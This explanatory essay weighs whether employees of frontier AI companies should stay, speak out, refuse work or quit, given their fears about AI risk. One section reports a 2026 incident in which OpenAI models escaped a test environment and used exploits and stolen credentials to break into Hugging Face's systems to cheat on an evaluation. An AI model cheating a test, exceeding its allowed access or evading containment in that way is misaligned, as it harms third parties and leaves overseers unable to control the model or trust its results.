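# Should AI company employees press for a slowdown? The ethics of working on a technology one believes is dangerous

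## What AI company staff believe about the danger, and the choices open to them

Whether AI company employees should press for slower development is a question of professional ethics that drew wide public attention in 2026. That year, people who build the most advanced AI systems said openly that such systems might kill everyone, and most of them kept building. Some of their colleagues think the fear is badly overblown, while a few others have quit over it. Still others accept that the danger is real and want the whole industry to slow down, and they must decide what that belief requires of them while they draw a salary from an AI company.

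### The companies and the work

A frontier AI company, or lab, trains the most capable AI models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) applies the term only to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Training starts with pretraining, in which engineers run an enormous amount of text through a neural network, using many thousands of specialised chips, until the network predicts text well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, write software and carry out long tasks without help. The company then tests the model, sells access to it, and spends the revenue and its investors' money on the next model, which is usually larger. A start-up founder interviewed for the paper estimated that the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that they have to show growing revenue to get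 it.

At an AI company, capability work is the research and engineering that makes models more powerful, such as improving pretraining, using chips more efficiently, or finding new ways to teach a model to reason or code. Safety work is meant to make models do what people intend (called alignment), or to detect and limit the harm when they don't. A safety researcher might test a model for deception, build a monitor that watches its actions, or try to work out what its internal computations represent.

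Safety work and capability work are hard to separate, yet much of the moral argument depends on this division, because an employee who fears the technology may feel that only safety work is innocent. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers who worried about alignment did much to develop this method, and it also helped turn raw text predictors into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use.

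*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that safety researchers aim to improve safety relative to general capability, and that they measure whether a new method also raises general capability. Suppose a technique halves a model's harmful answers but also makes the model much better at everything else. Its overall effect on safety is unclear by this standard, because a more capable model can do more damage as well as more good. The gain would be clearer if the technique halved harmful answers without changing general capability.

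Progress on safety is hard to measure. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that scores on some safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, correlate closely with general capability. More capable models then look safer on these tests, so a company can present ordinary commercial progress as progress on safety. The paper also describes how research can count as safety research simply because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher released it.

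*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, since more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. The executives also hope that powerful models will work out how to make later models safe. An employee's job title therefore cannot settle the moral question. If the executives are right, pretraining engineers contribute to safety too, but if they are wrong, some safety researchers are mainly helping to sell the technology they fear.

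### Recursive self-improvement

Most of the staff who want a slowdown are thinking of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors, so that each generation may arrive faster than the last. A company uses its current model to write code, run experiments and suggest better training methods, which produce a stronger model that does the same work faster. People set the pace as long as they choose the experiments and check the results. But checking takes time, and a professor who spoke to Field and colleagues expected that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would then try to remove the humans. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) lists several start-ups now working on it, including one called Recursive. Sceptics reply that each improvement will be harder to find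 than the one before, which would slow the process down. Nobody has yet seen it run without people, though in June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code its engineers merged.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an accident at OpenAI made the worry more concrete. The company revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had just released, and a stronger research prototype had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into another firm. They did so to cheat on an evaluation, Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported that day in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the models reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter the production systems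 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in order to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing only days later, then deactivated the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

The models were taking a hacking test, so it is unsurprising that they hacked, and cheating on a test is a long way from taking over the world. But no one had asked them to attack a real company, and the developer learned of the attack after the victim did, even though its staff had built the closed environment to prevent this sort of thing. A company that cannot reliably contain a model during a test should explain why it would be safe to let models train their successors before it does so. David Krueger, one of the researchers behind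 the interview study and the founder of the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand control of that training to a system that was not clearly aligned.

### What staff say they believe

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI, and two senior colleagues who were staying said publicly that he had described it correctly. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also reports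 that Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, a qualification many retellings omitted. He fears a superintelligence that comes out of recursive self-improvement.

Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they continue because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible developers. He also said that researchers can nudge models towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them. The plan, insofar as he thinks there is one, is to make models good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models.

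Staff at AI companies other than Anthropic are also worried. In a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

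These numbers are personal estimates, and Hubinger was not giving a company forecast. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that a subjective probability for an event without precedent is not a measurement. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a figure of 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty. It is not comparable to the failure rate of an aircraft part, which engineers can estimate from thousands of flights.

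Other staff have put the danger far lower. Joshua Achiam was OpenAI's head of mission alignment when the older post *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* examined his views. One reader who questioned him understood him to put the chance of misaligned AI killing everyone by 2032 at around one in a million. If that reader understood him correctly, his estimate is about a hundred thousand times lower than Hubinger's, and the slightly different end dates explain little of the difference. Outside the labs, The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans.

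There is also a selection problem, since Hubinger, Marks and Ceron Uribe all work on safety or alignment, which people often choose because they already fear the worst. Marks's remark about seniority doesn't rule this out, even though senior staff see the most. He offered no figures, and at a company that has long presented itself as the one most concerned with safety, the people who joined early and became senior may have been the most worried to begin with.

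Broader samples add only a little evidence. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about how soon it would come, and those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in frontier companies. But the team had invited 182 people and found some of the 25 by searching for people who had written about the subject, so the interviews show the range of informed opinion better than they show how common each view is. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts reached a wider pool of machine learning researchers. Nolan notes that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe. Unlike Hubinger's estimate, that answer had no ten-year limit, so the difference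 between their views is larger than the two percentages suggest.

Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them as incumbents, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). That may well be one of the companies' motives, but it is a weaker explanation of why individual employees would announce, under their own names, that their employer has no plan for the central problem. Whether the critics are right may not matter much to the ethical question. Staff who do not mean what they say are misleading the public about a matter of life and death, and those who do mean it owe some account of why they carry on, even if their estimates turn out to be far too high, because people have to act on the beliefs they hold.

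### What an employee can do

An employee at a frontier company who has reached that point can keep quiet and keep working, as many surely do. Or they can argue inside the company by raising the matter with managers, objecting to a particular training run, or asking for stricter conditions before a release. This may be difficult. Current and former employees who recorded videos for the nonprofit Palisade Research said that labs celebrate the people who build new models more than the people who urge caution.

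Staff can also speak publicly. Hubinger and Marks did so and kept their jobs, as did Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team, who wrote in her personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. Staff can petition government, as more than 1,200 of them did in July 2026 with a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They can also change the work they do. A pretraining engineer might ask to transfer to a safety team, or a group of engineers might refuse a specific task, such as building a system meant to automate AI research, while continuing the rest of their work. Finally, an employee can quit, quietly or with an explanation.

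The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for choices like these in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit is leaving an organisation one objects to. Voice is trying to change it, which for Hirschman includes appealing to a higher authority or to public opinion as well as complaining to the boss. Staying silent is neither exit nor voice. Quitting is exit, but a resignation letter that millions of people read is also voice. Transferring to other work within the firm is a partial exit. Collective refusal is the hardest to classify, because the engineers withhold their labour, as they would by leaving, but stay to bargain over it.

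Hirschman argues that a credible threat to leave can make managers listen, but that when leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses the critics most likely to improve it. He adds that loyalty can keep these people there long enough to speak up. His argument applies directly to a worried AI researcher with good job offers elsewhere.

All of these choices raise two questions, which people often confuse. The first is whether the work is permissible, given what the worker believes about it. The second is whether someone who wants a slowdown should turn to the employer, the government, colleagues or the public. Answering one does not settle the other. A researcher might conclude that capability work is wrong, resign, and still think that only governments can slow the industry. Another might think that safety work at a frontier company is entirely defensible,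 but that anyone who does it has a duty to press the company's leaders, who can delay a training run without waiting for Congress. Marks stays because he hopes his research will lower the chance of extinction, and he signed the petition to the US government. Someone could accept his reason for staying and still think he should have addressed the petition to his own chief executive.

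## The case for staying and building

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. Shortly before he started, he published an essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, that put the chance of this technology destroying the entire human future in double digits. He wrote that Anthropic might itself cause the disaster, that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try. Because he concedes so much to his critics, his remaining reasons for taking the job deserve serious consideration.

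People who stay give four main reasons: a careful company at the frontier is better than a careless one, insiders can shape decisions and safety work, a leading company can get good norms and laws adopted, and AI will do enough good to be worth some risk. Carlsmith relies on versions of the first three but rejects the fourth, while at least one OpenAI employee relies almost entirely on the fourth.

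### A careful company at the front

Marks said that companies like his carry on partly because they believe they are in a race against less responsible developers. If somebody is going to build superintelligence regardless, it matters who does. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, partly because he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that the comparison is only fair if one also imagines what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and that he is less sure of his answer than he would like to be.

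Whether building is safer than abstaining depends partly on how likely a rival is to build the technology anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that catastrophe has a 15% chance if the careful company builds it and a 30% chance if a rival does. If a rival is certain to build it when the careful company abstains, then building halves the risk. Now let q be the chance that a rival builds it in that case, and suppose that otherwise nobody does. Abstaining then carries a risk of 30% × q, so building is safer only when q is above 50%. More generally, q has to exceed the careful company's risk divided by the rival's. If the two risks were 25% and 30%, the threshold would be 83%.

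With several well-funded companies in the race, q is probably far above 50% for any one of them that stops alone, but it would be much lower if the others had agreed to hold back too. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay he published in 2026 as an Anthropic employee, Carlsmith considers a race between two countries. He assumes a 50% chance of extinction if your side builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other side does, and 10% if neither rushes. On these figures, rushing lowers the risk by 10 points if the other side will rush whatever you do, but raises it by 40 points if the other side would hold back. Rushing is therefore safer only if the chance that the other side rushes is above 80%.

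He compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others cooperate. Players who expect each other not to cooperate can all end up worse off, because each then has a reason not to cooperate either. This is a problem for the careful company, because its leaders give rivals a reason to keep going whenever they announce that those rivals will never stop.

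But companies rarely face a single choice between building and abstaining. They are already racing, and an employee's work changes the company's chance of arriving first. On the original figures, each percentage point added to that chance cuts the overall risk by 0.15 points, because in one case out of a hundred it replaces a 30% risk with a 15% one. But the same work may speed everyone up, as rivals copy the methods, raise money to keep pace and skip tests. If the speed-up adds 0.2 points to the risk, it outweighs the gain. The same comparison applies to a single engineer, whose effects are far smaller. An engineer who adds a thousandth of a point to the company's chance of winning does net harm if the speed-up adds more than 0.00015 points to the risk.

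The sums so far also leave out any system built after the first. Suppose the rival builds its own system a few months later and the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one system ends in catastrophe is then 40.5%, which is worse than the 30% that the rival posed alone. The argument therefore works only if the careful company quickly does something useful with its lead. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by a career advice nonprofit, suggests that such a company could use early, safe systems for safety research, information security and monitoring. It calls this defensive deployment and acknowledges that people dispute whether it would be possible.

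The argument depends mostly on the 15-point gap between the companies, which nobody has measured. There is some evidence that a gap exists. When 80,000 Hours last substantially revised its review, in August 2024, the website AI Lab Watch scored Anthropic highest on avoiding extreme risks, followed by OpenAI and DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. But those scores rated the companies' public behaviour, which is quite different from the chance that a superintelligence turns on its makers. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, saw less of a difference. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote when he resigned, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

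The gap may also shrink. 80,000 Hours expects commercial pressure to make the companies behave more alike, since they all need to develop more powerful AI quickly. If that pressure raised the careful company's risk from 15% to 25% while the rival's stayed at 30%, each point of lead would reduce risk by 0.05 points instead of 0.15, and a quarter of the earlier speed-up would cancel that benefit. The careful-company argument could therefore be sound when a company starts and wrong a few years later, without anyone there noticing the change.

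Some capability researchers acknowledge the harms of their work as well as its benefits. In a comment on *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a post urging lab staff to speak out, one such researcher at Anthropic called the work "probably good on net" because it is valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence. The researcher also considered the acceleration a downside, thought a global moratorium of a few decades would be a substantial improvement, and would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way. This position is coherent, but it depends on a judgement about how rivals would behave, which the researcher is not well placed to check.

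### What insiders can do

Carlsmith, who isn't a pretraining engineer, joined Anthropic because he thinks his background suits him to help write the document that describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, called a constitution or a model spec. He raises a serious objection to his own plan. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their spec, in which case a better spec won't help much. It is much harder to build a system that follows a rule against taking over the world than to write the rule.

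He gives the objection some weight but goes ahead for several reasons. A system could do terrible things while obeying a badly drafted spec. He expects the spec's content to affect how well a company can get its models to obey it. The spec also bears on other dangers, such as misuse by people seeking power. And he wanted a closer look at an industry he had written about from a distance for years, partly to find out what his own plan for solving alignment was missing.

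Other insiders can make a broader version of this case. Staff at a frontier company may have stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than they would find outside. 80,000 Hours highlights alignment research, work on policies for releasing models safely, some governance research, and information security, which includes preventing the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network). It argues that people in these jobs can reduce risk even if the company as a whole is making things more dangerous. Carlsmith agrees. He does not consider it decisive whether Anthropic does more good than harm, provided that his own work there does good, and he thinks some safety researchers he knows are right to work at companies he trusts less.

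*A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post from June 2026, argues that many kinds of safety research don't require frontier models, and that a company that left the race could study existing models and strike deals with other companies to use their latest ones. This is a good objection to staying for the sake of research that an outsider could do on an open model. It is a weaker objection to staying to guard Anthropic's weights or draft Claude's constitution. A company that depends on a rival for access also has to keep the rival happy, which may conflict with its researchers' job of finding embarrassing faults in the rival's models.

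Another defence is that the world spends so little on AI safety that a company adding similar effort to safety and capabilities should speed up safety far more. A commenter on *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of posts by a critic of Anthropic, put annual spending at about $0.1 billion on safety and $200 billion on capabilities. On those figures, an extra $0.1 billion for each would double safety spending and raise capability spending by 0.05%. But spending is a poor measure of progress, since the best-staffed company may advance capabilities by much more than its share of spending suggests. The argument also fails if safety progress is limited by the time ideas take to mature, which more money can't shorten.

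Insiders have influence as well as access, at least in principle. In the discussion under *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that working there was good for the world both through research and through "influencing the org to be safer in various targeted ways". The researcher doubted that a ban on superintelligence was politically achievable and preferred more incremental goals, and thought public calls for a ban would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and use up influence. 80,000 Hours is more cautious, saying that wanting to change a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there, though it can be a bonus. Its 2023 list of advantages included the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance and security, but the 2024 revision no longer included it.

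### Norms and laws

A leading company can also set an example that its rivals copy. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which committed it to having certain safeguards in place before developing or releasing more dangerous models. Within about a year, OpenAI had produced its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's policy influenced both, and credits AI companies with an instrumental role in the US executive order on safe AI. Carlsmith bases much of the case for Anthropic on this kind of influence. A leading company can demonstrate frightening behaviour in its own models, share what it knows with officials, and argue for regulation or a pause with more credibility than an outsider who has never trained a frontier model.

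The evidence for this argument so far is weaker than the theory. Companies can copy a safety policy document with little effort. Carlsmith notes complaints that Anthropic has quietly weakened commitments in its own policy. He hasn't looked into them in detail, but he takes them as a sign of how little voluntary policies can be relied on once competition intensifies. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. 80,000 Hours also warns that a company has a conflict of interest when it helps write the rules for its own industry.

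Carlsmith suspects he would push harder for some kinds of regulation than Anthropic does. He is also wary of any story in which the company does the right thing even though it cripples its business. This caution makes the argument much less appealing, because the laws that would do most to slow a dangerous race are the ones that would cost Anthropic most. The argument still has some value, since a company might well support modest rules that its rivals must also follow, and its support might help those rules pass.

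### Whether the benefits justify the risk

An OpenAI employee commenting on *Safety researchers should take public stance* opposes a pause, despite considering dangerous superintelligence likely the number one threat to humanity. The employee calls the odds of it killing or disempowering everyone in the next few decades "tiny" and argues that such systems will arrive later than merely powerful ones, that killing everyone on Earth is very hard, that few people want to do it, and that many will work to prevent it once they can see what the systems are like. The employee feels good about accelerating capabilities "to build technology that helps more people" and would happily support an advance ban on dangerous superintelligence alone.

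Someone with these beliefs can justify building AI by its benefits alone, without arguing that a worse company would otherwise win. A pause would withhold better medicine, cheaper expertise and economic growth from people who need them now. The employee also worries about a compute overhang. If chips accumulate while a ban holds back research, developers could use them all at once when the ban ends, and capabilities could jump, leaving little time to adapt. 80,000 Hours also takes this worry seriously, but notes that OpenAI weakened its own use of the argument when its chief executive, Sam Altman, pursued large ventures to produce more computing power.

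Carlsmith, by contrast, doesn't believe that the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI, even if they are serious, justify the current risk of building superintelligence. He thinks this is probably true even for someone who is selfish or cares only about people alive today, because they would do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learn more about safety. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway, but warns that people can misuse this argument, such as when they mostly want to be part of the action.

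A crude calculation shows why the two disagree. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then benefit people alive today on balance only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 20% could easily believe that another year of safety research would achieve this, but someone who puts it at one in ten thousand could not, because the total risk is already smaller than 0.7 points. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, as Carlsmith says, and a large overhang weakens it, but most of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the risk.

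The argument from benefits therefore gives people who think the danger is small or remote a respectable reason to build. Hubinger, who estimates the danger at more than 10%, can't rely on it unless he also thinks that waiting would do almost nothing to reduce the danger. Staff who share his estimate have to rely on the argument about the race instead.

### Which jobs the case covers

The case for staying is much stronger for some jobs than for others. Many people who worry about AI consult 80,000 Hours before applying, and its advice has become stricter. In its original 2023 review, 80,000 Hours said that broadly advancing capabilities was probably harmful, but that many such roles, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and could even be beneficial. It advised against a few kinds of work, such as making it more efficient to train very large models, and guessed that marketing and fundraising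 were somewhat likely to do harm.

Koehler (2024) explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that events in the following year had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about these jobs. OpenAI's board had fired Altman for alleged dishonesty and lost the struggle that followed. Several senior safety staff had then left, reportedly after the company failed to give them computing power it had publicly promised. The revised review, still in place in September 2026, keeps the old verdict of "it's complicated". But 80,000 Hours now says that the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly help the company succeed and speed up progress towards transformative AI. It recommends avoiding these jobs, including those in sales, communications, human resources and operations as well as pretraining, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome"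 about it as a force for good.

The review considers it a pretty reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work that mainly speeds up the development of AI systems nobody yet knows how to build safely. It allows exceptions, but gives little weight to the argument that someone else would take the job anyway. It advises those who do join to keep friends and savings outside the company, check whether their role has drifted from the one they accepted, and be ready to quit. It also reports that companies have suggested other roles to people who applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks.

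People already inside AI companies get a more urgent message. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a 2026 page written partly for frontier company staff, tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained commitments from it. The other two examples are former employees. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote the forecast AI 2027.

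### Motivated reasoning and money

Any defence of staying is open to doubt because the people who make it want to stay. One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought it made a full case for not working at Anthropic and then concluded the opposite, with Carlsmith "tying himself in knots". Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections and responses differently. That reply is partly fair, because a suspicious motive does not make an argument false. But nobody can check the numbers in the careful-company argument, so a person who wants it to justify staying can adjust any of them slightly without lying.

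Carlsmith accepts that his surroundings at Anthropic may change his mind for bad reasons. He had published many of his core views before joining and plans to stay in contact with people who see things differently. He doesn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, since some of their arguments may be good. He says he will treat it as a strong reason to leave if working at Anthropic stops him from writing publicly as much as he wants to. It would be more reassuring if he had also said in advance what else would make him leave. He also says there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone. A reader asked under what conditions, but the essay doesn't give any.

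Money makes the problem worse. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one commenter said the company was offering about $550,000 a year to mid-level engineers and researchers. Much of the pay at such companies comes as equity, which is worth more if the company does well. Another reader asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking it, arguing that someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't.

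Carlsmith largely agreed. He wrote that the conflict of interest is real and applies most to the company's leaders, who have the most equity and influence. He decided to accept the equity for now, partly so he could give money away and partly for his own security and freedom and to help his family, but he may give it up later. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said that the value of equity had no noticeable effect on decisions, and that social surroundings and a secure, high-status job were stronger sources of bias. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, which is true, and the employee couldn't rule out such influences by introspection.

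Some staff deal with the problem by pledging their shares to charity. According to one of them, Anthropic has matched donations three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half of their equity, and one to one for later ones, on up to a quarter. An early employee who pledges $1 million in shares could direct $4 million to charity. Pledging answers the charge of greed better than the charge of bias. A researcher who expects to fund malaria nets or AI safety groups with Anthropic shares still has a reason to hope that the share price holds up, and may find that reason more persuasive than personal gain.

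The people who give the advice have conflicts of interest too. 80,000 Hours recommends an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do. It discloses that he co-founded its largest funder, the organization Carlsmith left, and that he is married to Anthropic's president. Disclosure is the right policy, but a worried engineer may still have trouble finding a disinterested opinion.

### The reputation that good people lend

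When a respected researcher joins a company, outsiders may take it as a sign that the company is safe. Carlsmith partly accepts this objection. He says his choice does carry some signal, because he feels better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some competitors', and he wrote the essay to show how limited his endorsement is. He also accepts that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, which could lead to groupthink or make people reluctant to criticise the company. He decided to join even though he admits that this adds to the problem.

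A philosopher with a large readership can explain their views in an essay, but most employees don't write one, and a policymaker who hears that hundreds of safety researchers work at a company will not look up what each of them thinks. The Google DeepMind researcher argued that staff who want permission to give interviews have to be careful about what they say, and that listeners should allow for this. A critic in the same discussion, under *Safety researchers should take public stance*, called this caution "alignmentwashing" and argued that if a company won't let its researchers say in passing that the whole race is reckless, those researchers are helping to mislead the public and should probably work elsewhere.

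The critic seems right about researchers who privately believe that the race should stop and let interviewers think otherwise. The DeepMind researcher, though, doesn't think a ban is the best practical goal and saw public appearances as a small part of the job. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he joined Anthropic. The company approves what he writes about his work there, and he can publish freely on everything else as long as he speaks only for himself. Anybody with enough standing to ask for such terms probably should, and would learn something if the company refused.

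### Working against the companies from outside

Besides joining a careful company or doing nothing, people who worry about AI can oppose the companies. One critic complained that Carlsmith had ignored this option and thought he could be highly effective at, for instance, working towards an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. A reader of the original 2023 review had made a similar complaint to 80,000 Hours, urging people who worry about AI to put pressure on the companies through governance work, lobbying and public campaigns. 80,000 Hours replied that there was a good chance that a careful, leading AI project could substantially reduce existential risk, so it would be odd not to consider working at one.

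Carlsmith discusses the view that people should devote themselves to restraining AI development, and that they can do this better from outside AI companies, since the companies will resist restraint. He agrees that restraint is extremely important, but thinks somebody must also learn how to make AI systems safe, because most plans for a slowdown are meant to allow time for that work. He also isn't convinced that outsiders are always better placed to win restraint. A frontier company that publishes evidence of danger in its own models may do more for regulation than another campaigner would.

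He says much less about his own alternatives. He was unsure about the move largely because he might have done more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that. That is his right, but it leaves out the comparison that matters most for a worried employee. A job at Anthropic could do more good than harm and still do less good than a job at a government institute, a nonprofit that tests models, or a campaign for a treaty.

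His later essay is some evidence that an insider can still argue for restraint. Carlsmith writes that if a private company is going to risk killing everyone, it seems reasonable for the law to bar it from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. He published this under his own name while working for one of the companies that such a law would bind.

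## The case for refusing the work or quitting

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Like Carlsmith, Jacob Coxon thought that people at Anthropic took the danger of AI more seriously than people at some other companies, but he still concluded that he should leave, and resigned on 8 September 2026. He had joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on major projects including GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026) points out that many of the most prominent researchers to leave AI companies with public warnings had worked on safety. Coxon, however, had done pretraining research at both companies, and so had helped build the capabilities he now feared. Asked whether he regretted that, he said "definitely", though he added that the world had looked very different three years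 earlier.

He told Booth that he left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. AI's recent results in mathematics worried him because he feared that AI research itself would accelerate in the same way. The Hugging Face break-in made him think that models could plausibly escape human control.

In his resignation post he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", but he faulted them differently. OpenAI's staff, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He later said that many more people there had come just for the money or had not thought about the stakes, and that a culture of leaks made candid discussion difficult. People at Anthropic debated the danger openly, but he complained that they understood it and raced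 anyway, on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. The charge against Anthropic may be morally more serious, since people who knowingly run a risk usually have less excuse than people who never thought about it.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of misconduct. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, reports that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he was worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The Next Web also stresses that he never called the safety work at either company fake, only inadequate given the pressure on it. He had been at Anthropic for four months, so he might have missed something. But his argument doesn't depend on the company breaking a rule, because a company could fully follow its own safety policy and still build something it cannot control.

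Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before their shares vest, and Coxon left after four, so he received none. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He kept his equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which could benefit from bad publicity for Anthropic. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, and the slowdown he wants would probably make those shares worth less. The money he gave up is good evidence that he means what he says, but it is no evidence that his forecast is right.

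Before he left, he discussed the decision with many colleagues, who broadly agreed that the industry was taking serious risks. He said a kind of fatalism kept them there. They had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. In his post, he asked lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan describes this as a call to follow his lead, but a researcher could also answer it by staying and objecting.

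*Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hubinger and Marks backed him publicly, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The journalist Taylor Lorenz called the whole thing "sanctimonious doomer posting". Two months later, Coxon said at a Stanford event that he felt he was "still shouting into the wind", according to *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026).

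### Risk without consent

An engineer may accept a 10% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for interesting work, a large salary and the hope of curing diseases, but billions of other people face the same chance without having agreed to it. No engineer imposes that risk alone, but people can be responsible for wrongs they help others commit, which philosophers call complicity. A small share of a very large wrong can still be serious. If one engineer's work raises the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point, that comes to about 80,000 expected deaths among the just over eight billion people alive.

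Everyone imposes some risk on strangers, for example by driving. But the risk from a single car journey is tiny, most people who bear it also use the roads, and the public sets the rules through its legislature. William Saunders, who worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment and superalignment teams, applies a much stricter standard when the whole world is at stake. In *Principles for the AGI race* (2024), where AGI means AI that can do roughly most things a person can, he writes that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the world would probably have been too high for the first nuclear test. Hubinger's estimate for AI is at least a hundred times higher, although it covers a decade of work by a whole industry, while Saunders was considering a single decision.

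The careful-company argument is a better reply to this objection than the comparison with driving. If a careful company really would halve a 30% risk by building first, the public would have good reason to consent. But objectors can still ask who decides whether those figures are right, and at the moment it is largely people with a financial stake in the answer. They can also argue that the public should be asked even if it has good reason to agree, just as a surgeon must ask a patient who may well want the operation.

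### Speeding up the race

Capability work also leaves everyone less time to prepare. Saunders defines racing as doing something that would, by itself, be bad for everyone else, and justifying it by arguing that it makes you more likely to win and that your victory would be better for the world than your rival's. By this definition, you can be racing even if your rivals ignore you. If you work at a leading Western AI company and think slower progress would be better, all else equal, your employer is racing.

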